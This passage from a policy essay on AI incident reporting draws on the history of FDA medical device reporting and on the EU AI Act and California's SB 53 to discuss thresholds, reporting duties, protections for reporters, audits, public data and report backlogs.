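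Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, 2025) propose that reporting at first be mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for lesser harms. They argue that a system must be "incentive compatible", meaning that those who are supposed to report have reason to do it properly. Broad or vague duties may discourage them from reporting or give the regulator too much poor data.

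Near misses are the hardest incidents to fit into this scheme. In the 1990s device makers asked the FDA to stop requiring reports of malfunctions that had hurt nobody, which made up about a third of manufacturers' reports. They argued that the FDA had no time to evaluate these reports and could see the companies' own reviews during inspections. An FDA official told the GAO that the choice was between a proactive system and a reactive one. The agency can do without malfunction reports if it aims to learn of a dangerous device only after the device has killed or injured someone.

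The official was right about devices, but AI near misses could be far more numerous. If doctors at one hospital correct 5% of the 10,000 drafts an AI writes each month, the hospital has 500 corrections to sort through. It makes more sense to require individual reports of near misses that could have killed someone, and to collect the rest as monthly counts. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for near misses of any kind.

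Counting incidents also allows a third kind of reporting trigger, a statistical rise. Article 88 of the EU Medical Device Regulation requires this for medical devices and calls it trend reporting. The manufacturer's monitoring plan states the expected frequency of non-serious incidents and known side effects, the counting period, and the test for an increase. The manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in their frequency or severity if it could significantly affect the device's balance of benefits and risks and may put people at unacceptable risk. The regulator can then make its own assessment and order the manufacturer to act.

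There appears to be no public count of trend reports, so it is hard to tell how much manufacturers use trend reporting. The rule also lets manufacturers set the expected rate themselves, and one that sets it high will seldom have to report an increase.

A trend rule for AI would fail if companies counted only complaints. If one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to a complaint, the update in the example raises complaints from about 10 to about 15. Chance alone would produce 15 or more about 8% of the time when the average is 10, so this increase would not pass the usual 5% significance test. Expert review of about 7,700 random outputs from before the update and 7,700 from after it would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The rule should therefore use error rates from random review, with complaints as a supplement.

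In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems will need a plan for monitoring them after sale. The amending regulation of July 2026 requires the Commission to publish guidance with a template for that plan by 2 September 2027. The template could include an expected error rate and a threshold for reporting, although providers will not have to use it.

Lawmakers must also decide which companies a rule covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommends choosing them to fit the policy's goal and revising them as technology changes. SB 53's threshold is based on computing power, which makes some sense for catastrophic risks. The number of users is a better measure for wrong answers that people believe, because a small model with a hundred million users can mislead far more people than a huge one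 with a thousand.

### Who should report

Device law requires both manufacturers and hospitals to file reports, but hospitals have filed far fewer than Congress expected. In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office predicted about 40,000 more reports a year from hospitals and similar facilities. From 1992 to 1995 the FDA received about 3,200 a year. At least 57% of these were not legally required, often because the hospital had sent the FDA an injury report that should have gone to the manufacturer. Nearly half left out what happened to the patient.

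Late rules were partly to blame. The FDA did not publish the final regulation for hospitals until December 1995, four years after the duty began, and officials told the GAO that the earlier guidance was not enforceable. The Commission may be repeating this mistake. Its guidance on Article 73 was due by August 2025, but it appears not to have issued a final version.

In its first report on the 1984 reporting rule, published in February 1989, the GAO found that a third of the device firms the FDA had inspected did not know the rule existed. That November, the GAO testified that only about 25% of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. Some of the rest may have had nothing to report, so this figure doesn't measure how many broke the law.

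AI developers should have the main duty to report incidents, because they can compare many deployments and there are few of them to supervise. But they rarely learn what happened to the people affected, such as patients or voters. From December 2027, the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious incidents they identify. A short form with fields for the version, task, output and outcome would make this easier for small clinics unfamiliar with the Act.

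Dixon and Frase, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), propose a hybrid system for reporting AI incidents, with three channels: mandatory reports from organizations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Each channel would cover what the others miss. One authority would set minimum requirements to keep data comparable across agencies, and each agency could adapt them. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents, as transport safety boards investigate crashes.

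The scheme would cost more than a single reporting channel, but experience with medical devices supports it. Essure patients reported symptoms that a form for manufacturers might never have covered, and manufacturers reported thousands of deaths that hospitals did not.

Some of these reports could go to existing regulators instead of a new agency. Bommasani and colleagues expect that these regulators could handle some of the risks that a reporting system reveals, and that reviewing their powers would show where new ones are needed. A bank regulator, for example, already knows how to recognize a wrongful loan refusal. But a fault in one model could appear as a few loan complaints at one agency and a few medical complaints at another, so somebody would have to combine the records by model.

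### Protecting the people who report

People are less likely to report an error if the report can be used against them in court. Under US device law, a report is not an admission that the product caused harm, and since 1990 private litigants generally cannot use a hospital's report as evidence unless the reporter knew it was false. But FDA officials and medical representatives told the GAO in its 1997 review that fear of liability still deterred hospital staff from reporting, especially when a user had made a mistake. Legal protection evidently isn't enough if staff don't know about it or don't trust it.

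The European Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models likewise specifies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. This protects the company more than its employees. An engineer who reports a fault that a manager wants to keep quiet also needs protection from dismissal.

In aviation, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, runs a confidential reporting scheme for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and removes names before sharing what it learns. Pilots gain something by reporting a near miss, because the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within 10 days, unless there was an accident or a crime.

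ECRI's confidential network is the nearest equivalent to aviation's reporting system for AI in hospitals, though ECRI cannot waive penalties. Lawmakers could waive them, as in aviation, for deployers that promptly report an error that hurt nobody. Giving developers the same immunity for serious harm would be a mistake, because a company could then shield itself from its victims' claims by filing a report.

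### Checking that companies report

Inspections catch underreporting only if inspectors look for missing reports. The maker of a home apnea monitor, which sounds an alarm when a baby stops breathing, received at least 70 complaints between 1983 and 1989 linking the monitor to deaths. The company kept records of the complaints but did not fully comply with the reporting rule. According to GAO's *A Case Study of a Home Apnea Monitor*, the FDA made eight formal inspections between 1984 and 1989 but did not identify the underreporting or try to resolve it until four years after the rule took effect.

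An auditor could have found the problem by comparing the company's complaint file with its reports to the FDA. The same check would work for AI. If an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen complaints marked as not reportable and agrees with every decision, the share of wrong decisions is probably below 1%. The auditor should also read every complaint that mentions a death, since there will be few of them.

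Regulators can also compare reports from different sources. In fiscal years 1992 to 1995, manufacturers reported 5,976 deaths to the FDA, while hospitals and similar facilities reported 978. Some of the gap was not due to facilities breaking the law, because manufacturers then had to pass on reports from health professionals even when they believed their device was not involved. An FDA official said that identifying the hospitals that had broken the law would take a lot of time. With electronic records and a shared incident number, a computer could do most of the matching.

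Penalties can encourage companies to report on time, and the EU's are potentially large. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can fine a company for infringing any applicable provision of the AI Act. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses an inspection or withholds information the office has ordered it to provide. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for over half of all late device reports, so a few fines might greatly reduce late reporting.

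A penalty for late reporting can discourage a company from looking for problems. Most deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that never reviews its system's outputs will rarely miss a deadline. Any law that punishes late reports should also require companies to monitor their products, as the AI Act will for high-risk systems. Otherwise the most careful developers will have the most incidents to report and the greatest risk of a fine.

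### Open data or the regulator's files

MAUDE is public, so outsiders have found mislabeled deaths and late reports that the FDA had not publicized. By contrast, surgeons could not learn from the stapler reports because only the FDA had access to them.

AI laws tend to keep incident reports out of public view. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. In the EU, national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, but Article 73 of the AI Act does not provide for a public database.

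There are good reasons to keep some details secret. A report on how someone stole a model's weights could help others do the same, and a chatbot log may contain a patient's medical history. Companies may also write less candidly if competitors and lawyers will read their reports. But these reasons rarely apply to a whole report. A regulator could publish the product, version, task, type of error and severity, and withhold names, conversations and security details. If attackers could exploit a serious flaw, the regulator could delay publication until the developer had fixed it.

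Publishing reports also helps the people who submit them. In the 1990s, hospitals told the GAO that they sent in reports and heard nothing back, and one hospital executive was disappointed that there was no database to help choose devices. AI buyers similarly want to know which products keep making the same mistake.

### A flood of poor reports

The strongest objection to these rules is that regulators may collect far more reports than they can use, as the FDA did with medical devices. The FDA received about 2,500 voluntary reports of device problems a year before the 1984 rule, and about 18,000 reports a year over the three years after it. The GAO found a constant backlog that included more than 10,000 malfunction reports the FDA had not finished analyzing. The FDA used the data for little beyond recording and tracking problems.

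Congress then extended the reporting duty to hospitals, and the number of reports grew again. Manufacturers filed about 75,200 reports in fiscal years 1987 to 1990 and 282,700 in the next four years. Problems with silicone breast implants accounted for much of the increase. The FDA gave priority to deaths and injuries, and about 48,900 malfunction reports accumulated between March 1994 and April 1995. Many did not enter the database until 1996. In 1997 the GAO concluded that the system still did not provide early warning of problem devices.

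The GAO blamed this more on how the FDA handled reports than on the number of reports. It examined 30 reports that had started with hospitals and found that 29 recorded neither the cause of the problem nor any corrective action. When an FDA analyst reviewed them again, the cause was still unknown in 16. The FDA didn't track how long it took to act, so it could not know whether its warnings were early.

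The FDA disputed part of this, replying that it had screened the delayed reports for urgent hazards and that reports were only one of several safeguards. The agency also had some successes. Between 1985 and 1995, 25% of its classified recalls were associated with adverse event reports. A single report from a dialysis nurse about eight patients, three of whom died, led investigators to a pump that was leaching aluminum into the dialysis solution, and the FDA warned other clinics. But the FDA received 102 reports of people trapped in hospital bed rails, including 68 deaths, over five and a half years before it issued an alert.

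Staffing explains some of the trouble. The FDA had 15 analysts for about 100,000 reports in 1995. If they had split the reports equally and read them all, each analyst would have had about 16 minutes per report and no time for investigations. The whole program cost about $8 million in 1996. Gailmard and colleagues put the US AI Safety Institute's entire 2024 budget at $10 million, which is only slightly more, before adjusting for inflation.

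So the objection is a good argument against collecting reports that nobody has the staff to follow up, but a weaker one against reporting in general. Three common methods can reduce the workload.

**Triage** means reading the most urgent reports first. Language models can now sort 100,000 reports far faster than 15 analysts could, but people still have to follow them up. If a model picked out 5% of those reports and each took four hours to investigate, the agency would need about 11 full-time investigators. The main drawback is that low-ranked reports may contain the early warnings. The FDA's delayed malfunction reports, for example, described faults that had not yet killed anyone.

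**Sampling** means requiring full reports from only some organizations. ECRI proposed this for hospitals in the 1990s, to reduce duplicates and free staff for analysis. A manufacturers' association objected that hospitals differ too much for a small sample to represent them, and a hospital safety coordinator predicted that those outside the sample would stop reporting. The GAO worried about rarely used devices. If a regulator sampled 5% of hospitals at random, there would be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the sample included none of the 20 hospitals using a particular product. Sampling would therefore suit a widely used chatbot much better than a tool for one rare disease, and AI has many such niche products.

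Summaries of many similar events suit AI because one faulty update can produce the same error at hundreds of deployments. But the public could not see thousands of events that device makers reported in summaries, and those summaries often failed to describe the problem. An AI summary would need to give the number of events and uses, the versions and deployments affected, and a few full examples. The regulator should publish the summary with those counts.

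Existing schemes for reporting AI incidents collect different information, which makes incidents hard to compare. Sidhu and colleagues therefore propose a common reporting template, along with guidelines for monitoring. Busy people may still write careless accounts, but a form that requires the product version can keep reports without one out of the backlog.
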